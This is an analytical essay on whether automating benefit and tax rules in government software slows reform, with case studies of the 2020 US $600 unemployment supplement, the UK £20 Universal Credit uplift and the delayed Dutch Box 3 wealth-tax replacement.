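# How automating bureaucratic rules can freeze institutions against reform

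## How a legal rule becomes software, and why that might block reform

Governments use software to apply many of their rules. Tax agencies use it to calculate what each person owes. Software called an eligibility system determines who qualifies for benefits such as pensions, child allowances and food aid, and how much they receive. An encoded rule is a legal or administrative rule that programmers have written into such software. When a legislature amends a law or a court overturns part of it, someone must also change the encoded rule. Until then, the software keeps applying the old policy.

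Automation might therefore produce status-quo entrenchment, in which existing policy becomes more expensive or slower to change, whatever its merits. The question matters more now that governments can use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents that edit software could make policy cheaper to change, but agents that process claims could displace the officials who notice when a rule goes wrong. That displacement is part of a broader worry that AI safety researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

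### Weizenbaum's argument and its rival

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the classic version of this claim in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. On the usual account, American institutions were struggling with growth and complexity after the Second World War, and the computer arrived "just in time" to rescue them. Weizenbaum accepted the phrase but argued that the computer had saved social and political structures that people might otherwise have "radically renovated" or allowed to totter. *Computers as conservative technologies* (Stalder, 1999) quotes the passage at length.

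In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the engineer J. W. Forrester had advised the US Navy that a human organisation could not pass messages fast enough for modern air warfare. The military could have restructured itself or handed decisions to smaller units closer to events. The blog post *Computer power conserves power* (2021) sets out the argument that computers let it keep central planning and command instead. Another example was a pioneering computer banking system that Weizenbaum had helped to build for the Bank of America. He told ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, that the banks had faced a growing population writing more and more cheques, and that without the computer they "might have had to decentralize". Decentralising would have been a social invention, which the computer made unnecessary. None of this occurred to him while he was doing the work, which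 he remembered as hard and a lot of fun.

Nobody can check the story directly, because the decentralised Bank of America never existed. Its mechanism also differs from the one reformers face today. Weizenbaum argued that the computer relieved the pressure on an institution to reform. Once a reform bill has passed, the institution is already under pressure to change, and the difficulty is the work of changing the software.

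There is a good common-sense case that automation makes reform easier. When a rule changes, an agency that relies on thousands of officials has to retrain all of them, and some will misunderstand the new rule or quietly keep using the old one. If the agency relies on one program instead, it can edit the program once and apply the new rule to every case overnight. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) makes a similar comparison using two studies of racial bias that the economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote. The earlier study sent fictitious CVs to American employers and found that a white-sounding name raised callbacks by 50 percent. The later one examined an algorithm that helped health systems pick patients for extra care. Its designers had measured sickness by past spending, so it understated the needs of black patients, on whom society spends less.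 Fifteen years after the CV study, hiring managers' bias was still extremely hard to correct, while Mullainathan's team and the algorithm's manufacturer each already had a prototype that removed the algorithm's bias.

He was writing about a case of bias in which one engineering choice was at fault and the manufacturer was glad to fix it when he concluded that "changing algorithms is easier than changing people." A benefit rule has more parts, and whether the software can be changed overnight depends on which of them a reform affects. Following one rule from law to software is the easiest way to see this.

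### One rule, from statute to letter

Suppose a legislature creates a heating allowance. The act has one operative sentence: an adult resident whose income does not exceed $1,500 a month is entitled to $60 a month. Turning that sentence into a payment takes quite a lot of work.

1. The ministry issues a regulation that defines "income" as wages and pensions before tax. The minister can amend it by publishing a new version, and a court can strike it down.
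2. Analysts write a specification, the document that tells programmers what to build. They have to settle whatever the act and the regulation left open. The agency can revise the specification when it likes, though few people outside the project will ever read it.
3. Programmers write the code, which compares each claimant's monthly income with the limit and awards $60 or nothing. They may keep the limit in a table of values with start dates, or they may type 1500 into every calculation that needs it. From here on only the agency's developers, or its contractor's, can make a change, and they have to test it before release.
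4. Database designers decide what to store. They create one record per claimant, with that person's pay and paydays, and no link between people who live together, because the rule does not call for one. Anyone who wants such a link later must convert every existing record and then find the missing facts.
5. Other staff design the claim form, with boxes for the claimant's own pay and no room for an explanation. They can add a question in a day, but the answer is useless until the database has somewhere to put it.
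6. Lawyers approve the letters, which state the claimant's income, the limit and the reason for any refusal. The agency can reword them, with another round of legal review.

The specification fixes one reading of the law. For example, a cleaner who earns $700 every two weeks has two paydays in most months, but three in two months of an ordinary year. The act refers to income "a month", so the analysts have to decide what her monthly income is.

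| How the analysts treat two-weekly pay | Her monthly income | Her allowance over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Count the paydays that fall in each month | $1,400 in ten months, $2,100 in two | $600 |
| Treat four weeks as a month | $1,400 | $720 |
| Spread the year's pay over twelve months | $1,516.67 | $0 |

A lawyer could defend any of these. Officials at a counter would have faced the same question one claimant at a time, and would probably have given inconsistent answers. The analysts answer it once for everybody who gets paid this way, and they may not think of it as a legal question. Legislators, ministers and judges can still overrule them, but someone first has to notice the choice they made. Sometimes an appeal reveals it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, mention that an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the Dutch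 student grant system had translated the rules on travel expenses into their algorithm.

Finding the encoded rule gets harder as software ages. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, examined the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax and found the content of the decision rules "virtually untraceable". Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. Developers had been adding to the old applications for years beneath a more modern exterior, and some of the rules were in the digital forms that citizens fill in. Such software, which an agency still depends on but finds hard to change or replace, is called a legacy system. Front-line staff are often no better placed to intervene. Raso and Adelmant point out in *Bureaucracy* that welfare staff cannot correct errors in the earnings figures used for Universal Credit, Britain's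 main working-age benefit, because the figures come from employers' reports to the tax office.

### Raising the limit and counting the household

Suppose the legislature wants to reform the heating allowance, and one proposal raises the limit from $1,500 to $1,700. This is a parameter change, a reform that alters only a stored value, such as a rate, threshold or date. If the programmers kept the limit in a table, a developer only has to add a row with the new figure and its start date, and test it. Mullainathan's point holds fully here, since no amount of staff training could match this update.

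The reform's effect on the cleaner still depends on the analysts' old decision. If they spread her pay over the year, she goes from nothing to $720. If they counted paydays, the higher limit doesn't help her, because her two long months still come to $2,100, which is over the limit. A legislator who voted for the higher limit would have no reason to know this.

Backdating complicates even a parameter change. If the legislature votes in March for a limit that applies from January, the agency has to reopen the refusals it issued in between, and it has no record of people who saw the old limit and never applied. Zouridis and colleagues found that most IT systems have difficulty applying decisions retroactively. In the systems they studied, staff who withdrew a decision could not delete the code that recorded it and could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

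The other proposal counts household income instead of individual income. This might add only one word to the statute, but in the software it is a structural change, which needs new logic, new data or a new process. Someone must define a household and decide whether it includes a lodger or a grown-up son. The form needs new questions, and the database needs links between people that its designers left out. The agency has to write to every existing claimant for facts it never collected, then decide what to do about those who do not reply. It also needs rules for which of two claimants at one address gets the money and for what happens when a couple separates in the middle of a month. Each partner could also learn what the other earns from a letter that states the household's income.

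The same reform can be a parameter change in one agency and require more extensive work in another. Raising the limit is a parameter change only if the software stores the limit as a single value. If 1500 appears in forty places in the code, developers have to find all forty and make sure that none of them is a 1500 that means something else. An agency that already records who lives with whom, perhaps for another benefit, has much less to do when the legislature switches the rule to households. Early design choices make some later reforms easier and others harder, an example of what social scientists call path dependence. Harder reforms also tend to wait in an implementation queue, the backlog of system changes that a new reform must join before it can take effect.

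The household reform would have been hard for a paper office too, since it also needs new forms and a definition of a household. But caseworkers, unlike software, can start with a rule that is only partly worked out. They can follow a rough instruction, ask the extra question the next time a claimant comes in, and use their judgment about the lodger until the ministry decides.

### From deciding cases to deciding in advance

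Caseworkers can improvise because they have discretion, the authority to choose among lawful outcomes in an individual case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued in 1980 that their routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy. Bovens and Zouridis described how Dutch agencies moved away from that model in two stages. The agencies first became "screen-level" bureaucracies, in which staff mostly feed cases into a computer, and then moved toward "system-level" ones, in which staff build and maintain the systems and handle no routine cases.

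The main example is student grants. Officials originally knew many of the students and decided largely as they saw fit. They gave women less because they assumed women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department turned down a student after seeing him arrive by car. Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print decisions. Each automated step required staff to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials only accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new act specified the assessment in elaborate detail. Form processors replaced the allocating officers, and a person considered the merits of a case only if the student objected.

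Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into decision trees, choosing definitions and filling in vague terms. The analysts exercised this discretion when they decided how to count the cleaner's paydays.

Automation can both help and hinder a reformer. Street-level officials can blunt a reform they dislike, so a new law may change little in practice. With full automation, Bovens and Zouridis wrote, legislature and execution run in principle "completely parallel to one another", which is close to ideal for a legislature that wants obedience. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, report an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automation also serves freedom and equality, because it leaves people less dependent on the arbitrary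 will of an official. But automation hinders reform when the law changes and the software does not, because by then the agency has few people left who could apply the new law by hand or soften the old one until the software is updated.

Automation can also reshape the law. Bovens and Zouridis note that software suits statutes with an if/then structure much better than statutes that list interests for an official to weigh, and that automating puts an agency under more pressure to formalise its rules. When the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law in 1990 and introduced a large new information system, prosecutors lost the power to reduce a fine when a road sign had been missing, because neither the new law nor the new organisation provided for this. A legislature that wanted to give the heating allowance to "anyone who cannot reasonably keep warm" would face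 the same difficulty, because conventional software cannot apply that ordinary legal standard without a person somewhere in the process.

Software in these agencies keeps changing. Zouridis and colleagues describe developers at the Dutch fines agency who work apart from its main operations and regularly propose small improvements, which managers accept or decline. A minister or senior manager still has to formally approve every new application or link, so if policy does freeze, a loss of legal authority is unlikely to be the cause. I would look instead at what the agency knows about its own rules and how much work each change takes, although the Dutch research was not designed to measure either.

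### What would count as evidence

Kraemer and Dutton (1979) tested a claim related to Weizenbaum's in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, using questionnaires and site visits in 42 American cities to find out which officials gained influence from computing. They judged that computing had shifted the influence of at least one official in about 80 percent of the cities, mostly by modest amounts, and that it tended to favour those who were already strong. Mayors tended to gain where mayors were powerful, and professional managers where managers ran the city. City councils were the only group that lost influence more often than they gained it. Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing tends to support "the interests of the status quo versus the interests of ...". This is only indirect evidence that software blocks reform, because they rated influence inside city hall at a single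 point in time and did not follow a particular reform to see whether a computer system held it up.

A later review makes it harder to tell whether software itself blocks reform. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, Kraemer and King (2003) reviewed decades of research and found the same reinforcement of existing arrangements. They attributed it to the managers who choose and direct computer systems, who mostly do not want their organisations to change. One of their examples is a set of American projects from the 1970s that aimed to integrate local social services by pooling their information. The agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and both the systems and the reform failed. Anyone who blames software for a failed reform has to rule out this sort of explanation, in which the reform lacked support and would have failed without computers too.

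A useful test starts with a reform that somebody with authority has already decided on, such as an act with a start date or a court judgment, and checks whether a computer system blocked it, delayed it or changed its content. A minister's word is weak evidence, since a minister who never liked the reform can blame the system. Work estimates, audits and testimony from the people who maintain the software are better evidence. So is a policy that makes sense only as a workaround. For example, if the legislature had voted to base an allowance on household income and the agency instead cut it by a flat $20 for anyone who shares an address, there would be good reason to suspect the software.

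Comparisons are more informative than any of these. If two states adopt the same reform and one applies it in weeks while the other takes a year, the difference between their systems is a plausible cause, though staffing and money need checking too. Comparing one agency before and after it replaces its software is also useful. Paper offices provide a baseline, because they also needed time to print forms and retrain staff, and only delay beyond that counts as evidence of entrenchment.

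Any collection of cases is likely to err in both directions. The published record probably exaggerates how often software blocks reform, because stalled reforms make the news and routine changes, such as a developer adding a row to a table, do not. It also misses some ideas that officials drop before announcing them because they know their system's limits. Weizenbaum's decentralised banks would be in that group, which is why his original claim is much harder to test than the narrower one about reforms already adopted.

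## Emergency benefit increases in 2020: the United States and the United Kingdom

In March 2020 the American and British governments decided to raise benefits for people losing work to the pandemic, and both wanted the money to arrive within weeks. Emergencies are a good test of whether software obstructs reform, because a government in a hurry has little reason to invent delays. In the United States, old software changed the form of the increase. In the United Kingdom, people on a newer benefit got it within days, but people on older benefits never did.

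### Why every unemployed American got the same $600

American states run unemployment insurance under federal oversight, each with its own benefit formula and computer system. Most replace roughly half of a worker's previous wages up to a weekly maximum, which ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $823 in Massachusetts, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Helping Unemployed Americans* (2020). The average payment in late 2019 was $378 a week.

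Many in Congress wanted to replace each worker's whole wage while the pandemic kept people at home. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) cites Wendell Primus, a senior adviser to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, as saying that policymakers wanted to raise the replacement rate, the share of earlier earnings that benefits replace, but knew that doing so in old state systems would greatly delay the money. Republicans wanted much the same calculation for a different purpose, to cap benefits at each person's earlier earnings. Forty-seven of them voted for the cap in the Senate, and states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems for it. The CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion relief law that Congress passed in March 2020, instead added $600 a week to every claimant's benefit until the end of July.

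Both rejected ideas require a supplement that differs from person to person. The software has to find what a claimant used to earn in a week, subtract the state benefit and pay the difference, then do it again whenever the state benefit changes. Here are the results for an imaginary state that pays half of earlier wages up to $500 a week:

| Earlier weekly wage | State benefit | Supplement that restores the full wage | Total with a flat $600 | Share of earlier wage |
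|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $200 | $800 | 200% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,100 | 110% |
| $1,600 | $500 | $1,100 | $1,100 | 69% |

Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) attributed the flat sum to ageing state mainframes that could not calculate different payments for each worker. That can't be quite right, because the same mainframes already calculated a different state benefit for each worker. More likely, they were not programmed to do a second calculation on the same wages or to pay a federal sum that varied between claimants. Congress had raised benefits by a fixed $25 a week in 2009, and many states had to set up separate payment systems to handle even that. Andrew Stettner of the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, told Reuters that states had probably saved the 2009 code and could reuse it. That code would not have helped with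 a sum tied to wages. A legal textbook's chapter on *Unemployment Insurance* also treats the difficulty of rewriting the software as a plausible reason for the flat amount.

So the $600 was close to a parameter change, while matching each person's wage would have been a structural one. The CARES Act also made a structural change, which allows a rough comparison. It opened unemployment benefits to self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary programme excludes. CNN's *Unemployed workers in 29 states now getting 600 boost in benefits* reported that 29 states were paying the extra $600, but only Rhode Island, Louisiana and Texas had started the new programme for these workers. Many of the other states expected to need a few more weeks, because covering new categories of people required a much bigger update to their systems. Some of that delay may have come from waiting for federal guidance,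 which the Labor Department issued only in early April.

Congress had chosen $600 because, added to the average state benefit, it would replace the average worker's full pay. But few workers earned exactly the average wage, and University of Chicago researchers estimated at the time that 68 percent of eligible unemployed workers would receive more in benefits than they had lost in pay, with the median worker getting 134 percent of earlier earnings. The average unemployed worker received 29 percent more than their old pay in Maryland and 77 percent more in New Mexico.

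The states estimated the six to eight months themselves, and because they would have had to do the work, they may have had reason to overstate it. But the Senate Republican Policy Committee repeated the estimate in June without disputing it, although it had counted against a proposal that the party's own senators supported. On the Democratic side, Pelosi's adviser gave a similar account. Even if the true figure was half the estimate, a wage-matched supplement would have arrived about when the $600 was due to expire. The software therefore seems to have ruled out wage-matching for the first months of the emergency.

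Congress could still choose the size of the flat sum. Any flat sum overpays some workers and underpays others, and the amount determines how many are in each group. In the imaginary state, a $300 supplement would have left the worker on $1,000 a week with only 80 percent of her wage, while the one on $400 would still have gained. A $300 supplement did follow later. Matt Weidinger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested giving the states money and letting them decide how to use it. Congress could also have paid the flat sum at first and had states program a wage-matched one for the autumn. By June, House Democrats had voted to extend the $600 until the end of January 2021, by which time the states' six to eight months would have been over.

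### Did older systems pay more slowly?

Every state had to add the same $600, which makes it possible to compare old systems with newer ones. Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, divided the states by whether their unemployment system still ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959. In 2020, 28 states used it and 22 had moved to something newer. He then compared how far card spending fell in the two groups after the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March 2020. Simplified, his equation is:

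spending in a state on a given day = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state, after 13 March) + controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the day effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country that day. β is the extra change in the COBOL states. The spending data cover about a tenth of American card purchases, and each state's spending is measured relative to January 2020.

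In the May 2026 draft, spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states, without any controls. But COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents stayed home more, so they would probably have spent less regardless of their unemployment software. Controlling for each state's 2016 Republican vote share reduced the gap to 2.8 points. It stayed between 2.4 and 2.8 as Navarrete added controls for infection and death rates, features of each state's economy and the unemployment rate. The gap peaked at 4.4 points eleven weeks after the declaration and was still 2.4 at the end of the year.

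His explanation is late payment. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5 percent of claims in either group waited more than 70 days for a first payment, and COBOL states had fewer such delays. In every month of the second half of 2020, the share was above 15 percent in both groups, and it had risen 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states, or about 4 points more with further controls. People who are waiting for benefits cut their spending, which lowers other people's incomes, and some people may have given up on claiming.

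Spending patterns partly support this. People in the richest quarter of households were the least likely to lose their jobs, and Navarrete found no clear gap among them. But he also found no strong effect among the poorest quarter, which fits less well. He suggests that the data for this group are noisier, or that people who need the money for rent and food are less likely to give up.

A gap of 2.8 points also looks suspiciously large. Navarrete cites an estimate by Ganong and colleagues that the whole $600 supplement raised national spending by 2.7 percent. It seems unlikely that slower payment reduced spending in the COBOL states by about as much as the supplement added, because most claimants there did not wait 70 days and the other states had long delays too. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Navarrete's covers only card spending and includes knock-on effects on the local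 economy. Still, some of the gap probably reflects caution about the virus that a state's vote share doesn't capture.

An earlier version, Brookings' *COBOLing together UI benefits*, put the lost output at $105 billion or more. The 2026 draft lowers the estimate to at least $40 billion, counting only April to July and leaving out things that people seldom buy by card, such as housing and health care. Even the lower figure is far more than replacing the software would probably cost. Wisconsin signed a modernisation contract worth up to $16.5 million, and if every COBOL state paid the same, the total would be under $500 million, assuming no contract ran over budget.

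Using COBOL is a rough proxy for having an outdated system because, as Navarrete points out, the language can do anything a newer one can. States that still used it may also have had clumsier websites and older mainframes, and they struggled to find people who could change the code. Some programmers came out of retirement to help. Wisconsin's system had grown to about 8.6 million lines of code over 50 years. Any of these problems could have slowed payments, and Navarrete does not claim to separate their effects.

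A bigger limitation of the comparison, as evidence about reform, is that every state faced a flood of claims and a change of rules in the same weeks. New claims stayed above the pre-pandemic record in every remaining week of 2020, which would have strained an old system even if Congress had changed nothing. The payment data also leave out the new programme for self-employed and gig workers, where the rules had changed most. Wisconsin's experience suggests that the new rules may have mattered. In earlier years its system had rejected 50,000 to 100,000 claims, which staff then had to sort out. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000, and the unit that handled them grew from 16 people to 140, partly because the new federal programmes made each claim more complicated. Navarrete's results are decent evidence that old systems fail under sudden strain, but the states' rough estimate of six to eight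 months bears more directly on whether software blocks reform.

### The £20 that went only to Universal Credit

The British case comes closer to one reform tried on two systems. Universal Credit was gradually replacing six older means-tested benefits. Almost everyone making a new claim had to claim Universal Credit, but many existing claimants remained on the older benefits. One of these benefits was Employment and Support Allowance, for people whose health limits their ability to work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran Universal Credit on software that an in-house team had built and kept updating. It ran Employment and Support Allowance and two similar benefits, Income Support and income-based Jobseeker's Allowance, on much older systems.

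On 3 March 2020, a deputy director asked staff how quickly they could temporarily change the rates of Universal Credit and the older benefits, the department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). The chancellor announced the Universal Credit increase on 20 March, and it took effect ten days later. It gave a single person over 25 a standard allowance of £409.89 a month instead of £323.22, according to the High Court judgment quoted in rightsnet's *T & Ors, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (2022). The increase was worth about £20 a week and lasted until October 2021. It did not apply to the basic allowance in Employment and Support Allowance, which was £74.70 a week in the spring of 2021. *Legacy benefits and the Universal Credit uplift*, an academic note on the case, puts the number of people on the older benefits who missed out at about 1.8 million.

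Raising a weekly benefit rate can be difficult, even though the rate is only a stored value. In *Witness Statement of Kerstin Parker*, Parker (2021), the department's deputy director for Universal Credit policy, explained why to the High Court. By March 2020 staff had already entered the April rates into the older systems, and they could change rates only at weekends, when front-line staff were not using the system. Many rates were also linked, because one benefit can reduce another or unlock a top-up. Parker feared a "domino effect" of errors that the IT team would have no capacity to predict or correct. The department had never tested a change outside the annual cycle, and it judged the risk of paying people wrongly, or not at all, to be too high. In the heating allowance example, this would be like storing the $1,500 limit in a single table that many other calculations used, without anyone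 knowing how a change would affect them.

Even the ordinary annual increase took months. Staff had to start programming the rate for April 2021 to March 2022 in November 2020. The timetable for extending the Universal Credit increase in spring 2021 was very different. Officials sent ministers the regulations on 11 March and asked for an answer by 15 March, so that the government could lay them before Parliament on 16 March. DWP's *The Universal Credit (Extension of Coronavirus Measures) Regulations 2021* (2021), the submission to ministers, describes the request as urgent.

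Universal Credit's software also limited what ministers could do. They had asked whether the department could help only people who had lost their jobs or much of their earnings because of the pandemic. Neil Couling, the official in charge of the Universal Credit programme, told the inquiry that the software could not identify these people, and that a targeted increase would have meant designing and coding a new version of the system (*Witness Statement of Neil Couling CB, CBE*, 2025). So everyone on the benefit got the same £20, including people whose income had not changed. When ministers considered a one-off payment in January 2021, it was estimated to take 12 to 14 weeks.

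One of the quickest changes needed hardly any programming. Universal Credit normally assumes that an established self-employed person earns at least a certain amount. Couling thought the department could quickly suspend this rule for people who were self-isolating by telling jobcentre staff to treat them as "not gainfully self-employed".

Couling also resisted other proposals because his technical teams were busy adapting a service built around face-to-face meetings to run remotely while claims surged (about 136,000 came in on a single night in late March). Any new policy would have competed for the same people. This constraint was unrelated to the age of the code, so it can delay changes to modern systems as well as old ones.

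Quince (2025), the minister responsible for delivering Universal Credit, told the inquiry in *Witness Statement of Will Quince* that a percentage increase would not have been possible because it would have required complex calculations for each claimant. This makes sense for a percentage of each person's whole award, but it is not convincing for the standard allowance. That had only a handful of rates, which depended on age and on whether the claimant had a partner, so a percentage increase would have required only one new figure for each rate. Quince also said that he had relied on officials for advice about the systems and was in no position to test it.

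### What ministers could have done

Parker was defending the department in court, and Couling had spent years in charge of the newer system, so neither is a neutral witness on the older one. The emails of 3 March 2020 are better evidence. According to Couling, they described practical problems with raising the older benefits, more than two weeks before the chancellor announced anything. If ministers had already made the decision and were using the computer problem as an excuse, it would probably have come up later. The software explanation is therefore fairly convincing for March 2020.

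That explanation holds up less well for the following year. Ministers could next change the older rates in November 2020, and they had plenty of notice. In June the Work and Pensions Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, had urged the government to raise the older benefits too. Its chair, Stephen Timms, said in a statement carried by Wired-Gov that people on them had "slipped down the list of priorities". On 25 November ministers announced only the routine annual increase. The next day the House of Commons passed a resolution calling for the older benefits to be raised too, which Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020) reproduces.

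According to Parker, the Universal Credit increase was due to end in April and ministers had not decided whether to extend it, so they had no policy reason to raise the older benefits. By the time they settled on an extension in early 2021, staff could no longer reprogram the older rates for that April. The software did narrow ministers' choice. They would have had to decide in November, when nobody could forecast how the pandemic would go, and commit to a full year, since withdrawing the £20 in October would have been another mid-year change. But they could have chosen a full year's increase if they were willing to pay for it. Quince recalled his frustration that the chancellor and the prime minister's office wanted to wait until the spring to decide whether to extend the increase.

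The older system's timetable also affected which reforms ministers considered. In January 2021 the prime minister, the chancellor and the work and pensions secretary discussed a list of options. One was a permanent £20 increase to Universal Credit from that April and to the older benefits a year later.

The government could also pay people without changing a weekly rate. In 2020 it had raised Working Tax Credit, one of the six benefits that Universal Credit was replacing, by £20. In 2021 it paid recipients a single £500 instead of extending that increase. A different department ran that benefit, so this doesn't prove that DWP could have done the same for people on Employment and Support Allowance. Even so, officials estimated that a one-off payment on Universal Credit would take about three months, and a wait of that length would have been better than eighteen months with no extra money.

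Parker pointed out that people on the older benefits could switch to Universal Credit if they wanted the £20. But for most of the first year, until 27 January 2021, a rule barred people from claiming Universal Credit if they received the severe disability premium, an extra payment mainly for disabled people living alone. One claimant in the court case said he did not want to switch because he would have to wait five weeks for his first payment, although the department offered repayable advances.

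She also told the court that the government would not have wanted to raise the older benefits even if the department could have overcome every technical problem. The government's aim was to support people who had suddenly lost income, and most people on the older benefits had not. Her statement suggests that technical limits were not the deciding reason for not raising them.

### The discrimination case

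Four people on the older benefits challenged the government in the High Court. Two received Employment and Support Allowance, one Income Support and one Jobseeker's Allowance. All four argued that the government had treated them worse because of the benefit they were on, in breach of Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination in how people enjoy the Convention's other rights. Three of them also argued that the policy put disabled people at a disadvantage, even though it did not mention disability, because disabled people made up a larger share of those on the older benefits than of those on Universal Credit. Garden Court Chambers' *High Court rules it was lawful to restrict £20-a-week covid uplift* (2022) explains that their lawyers said this called for a clear and substantial justification.

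Mr Justice Swift dismissed the case in February 2022. He held that being on a particular benefit is not a status that Article 14 protects. Disability is a protected status, so on the second argument he had to decide whether the government had justified the difference in treatment, and he found that it had. He reasoned that the government could lawfully direct its help to people who had just lost work and had to adjust to a lower income, all of whom would be claiming Universal Credit. He acknowledged that the regulations did not try to separate new claimants from people who were on Universal Credit before the pandemic, and that anyone relying on the older benefits would suffer hardship. But he regarded the decision as a "political judgment" made at a time of national disruption, and held that a court should allow the government some latitude in making it.

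This reasoning doesn't easily explain why long-standing Universal Credit claimants also got the money. Osbornes Law, the claimants' solicitors, says in *Court of Appeal Dismisses Legacy Benefits Claim* that the evidence gave no reason to think new claimants had greater need than people already on benefits. The government's best reply is Couling's later account that ministers asked for a narrower scheme but the software could not deliver it. On that account, software limits explain why some people got an increase that ministers had not meant for them, and excluding the older benefits was at least consistent with the policy.

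The Court of Appeal considered only whether the judge should have assessed the justification at the time of the hearing as well as at the time of the regulations. It dismissed the appeal in 2023. Landmark Chambers' *Exclusion of legacy benefits from Covid 19 uplift justified* reports that the court accepted the government's account of its aim, which was to help people facing a particular kind of financial disruption and not only to relieve poverty. The government won because it persuaded judges that its choice of whom to help was defensible. Neither ruling depended on how hard the older computers were to change, so the litigation provides no independent check on Parker's technical evidence.

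### The 2022 dispute over a mid-year increase

The annual timetable caused trouble again in 2022, when prices were rising fast and the government came under pressure to raise benefits before the following April. If staff must program a rate in November and people live on it until March sixteen months later, its real value can fall throughout that time. Ministers cited the benefit computers as an obstacle to a mid-year increase and proposed one-off payments to people on old and new means-tested benefits through the Social Security (Additional Payments) Bill.

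In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security (Additional Payments) Bill*, Timms asked why changing benefit rates still took four or five months. The department had long been commissioning front ends, newer software through which staff use the old programs, and he wanted to know why these had not allowed faster changes. A likely reason is that a front end leaves the old calculations in place, as in the Dutch tax and child benefit systems. His committee had already told the department in June 2020 that relying on antiquated systems for years to come was "simply not tenable".

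Some people doubted that the obstacle existed. An anonymous source told The Canary, a left-wing news site, that the code for Employment and Support Allowance was modern enough to adapt because the benefit did not exist in the 1980s. One unnamed source is weaker evidence than several named officials, and a newer program can still depend on older ones.

However hard the code was to change, it constrained ministers less in 2022 than in March 2020, because they had known about the delay for at least two years. They could have raised Universal Credit alone, as they had before, although that would have left people on the older benefits behind again. The one-off payments bypassed the rate tables, so the claim that the system could not deliver an increase was at most true of one kind of increase on one set of benefits. The payments did not raise the weekly rate that people would live on afterwards,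 and whether to raise it was for ministers to decide.

Parliament passed the act that created Universal Credit in 2012. In October 2025 Couling told the inquiry that the department had finished moving people to it from the older income-based benefits and could now raise benefits more easily in a crisis.

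## The Dutch wealth tax: a court ruling that waits for a computer system

The claimants in the British benefits case lost, so the department did not have to reprogram anything. In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court ruled against the government on 24 December 2021 over its tax on savings and investments. Nine days earlier, the parties forming the next cabinet had agreed to replace that tax. Despite the political agreement and the court ruling, the replacement has not taken effect almost five years later, and the government is now aiming for 2029.

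### Taxing an assumed return

Dutch income tax sorts income into three "boxes", and Box 3 covers savings, shares, second homes and other assets. Since 2001 the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has taxed an assumed return on these assets instead of their actual return. If the assumed return is 4 percent, someone with €100,000 above the exempt amount pays tax on €4,000, whether she earned €100 in interest or her shares rose by €15,000.

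The Supreme Court found that this violated the principle of equality in combination with the right to property, according to the Council of State (Raad van State, 2024), which advises the government on bills. Both protections come from the European Convention on Human Rights, and the British claimants relied on the same equality provision, Article 14. In June 2024 the court added that taxpayers must be able to show that their actual return was lower than the assumed one. If they can, the authority has to tax the lower figure.

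An assumed return is easy to automate because the software only has to multiply the value of the assets by a percentage. Under the bill to replace it, the Actual Return in Box 3 Act, the software would have to add up interest, dividends and rent, work out how much each asset gained or lost in value during the year, and carry losses forward to later years. It would also have to apply a different rule to property and shares in start-ups, which taxes a rise in value only when the owner sells.

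Much of this information isn't in any government database. The Belastingdienst's *Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (2025), an official assessment of whether the authority could carry out the bill, counts about 3.9 million people with Box 3 income. About 2.5 million have only bank and savings accounts, and the authority can still pre-fill their returns with data from banks. The other 1.4 million own things such as property, unlisted shares or foreign accounts, and would have to keep their own records. About 200,000 properties have no usable official valuation.

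The authority judged the changes to its systems drastic but technically feasible. It estimated a one-off cost of €13.9 million for automation, while running the new tax would cost €112 million a year, mostly to pay about 877 extra staff. The software was not especially expensive, but the authority lacked people who could work on the old system it had to change.

### The letter of October 2024

The planned start of the new tax moved from 2025 to 2026, then 2027, then 2028, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Box 3 blijft nog jaren staan* (2026). The court rulings of 2024 can't explain the first two delays, because 2027 was already the target before them. The old software probably played a part, since the authority would not introduce the new tax until it had replaced most of that software. The authority had expected to finish the replacement by the end of 2026, with the tax beginning in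 2027. When the replacement slipped to the end of 2027, the start of the tax moved to 2028.

Folkert Idsinga, then the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for tax, explained that last delay in a letter to parliament on 14 October 2024 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2024). The income tax systems still depended on Cool:Gen, an obsolete software development tool. Idsinga wrote that it was complicated to implement changes in the law quickly and correctly in these systems. Expertise in Cool:Gen was also growing scarcer inside and outside the tax authority.

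The June 2024 rulings required repairs to the existing Box 3 tax, and the government gave those repairs priority. Some of the staff replacing Cool:Gen had to do the repairs instead, which delayed the replacement by 9 to 12 months. According to Idsinga, hiring more people was not a solution because too few people know Cool:Gen. The authority had already expanded its IT capacity for income tax by 60 percent since 2021.

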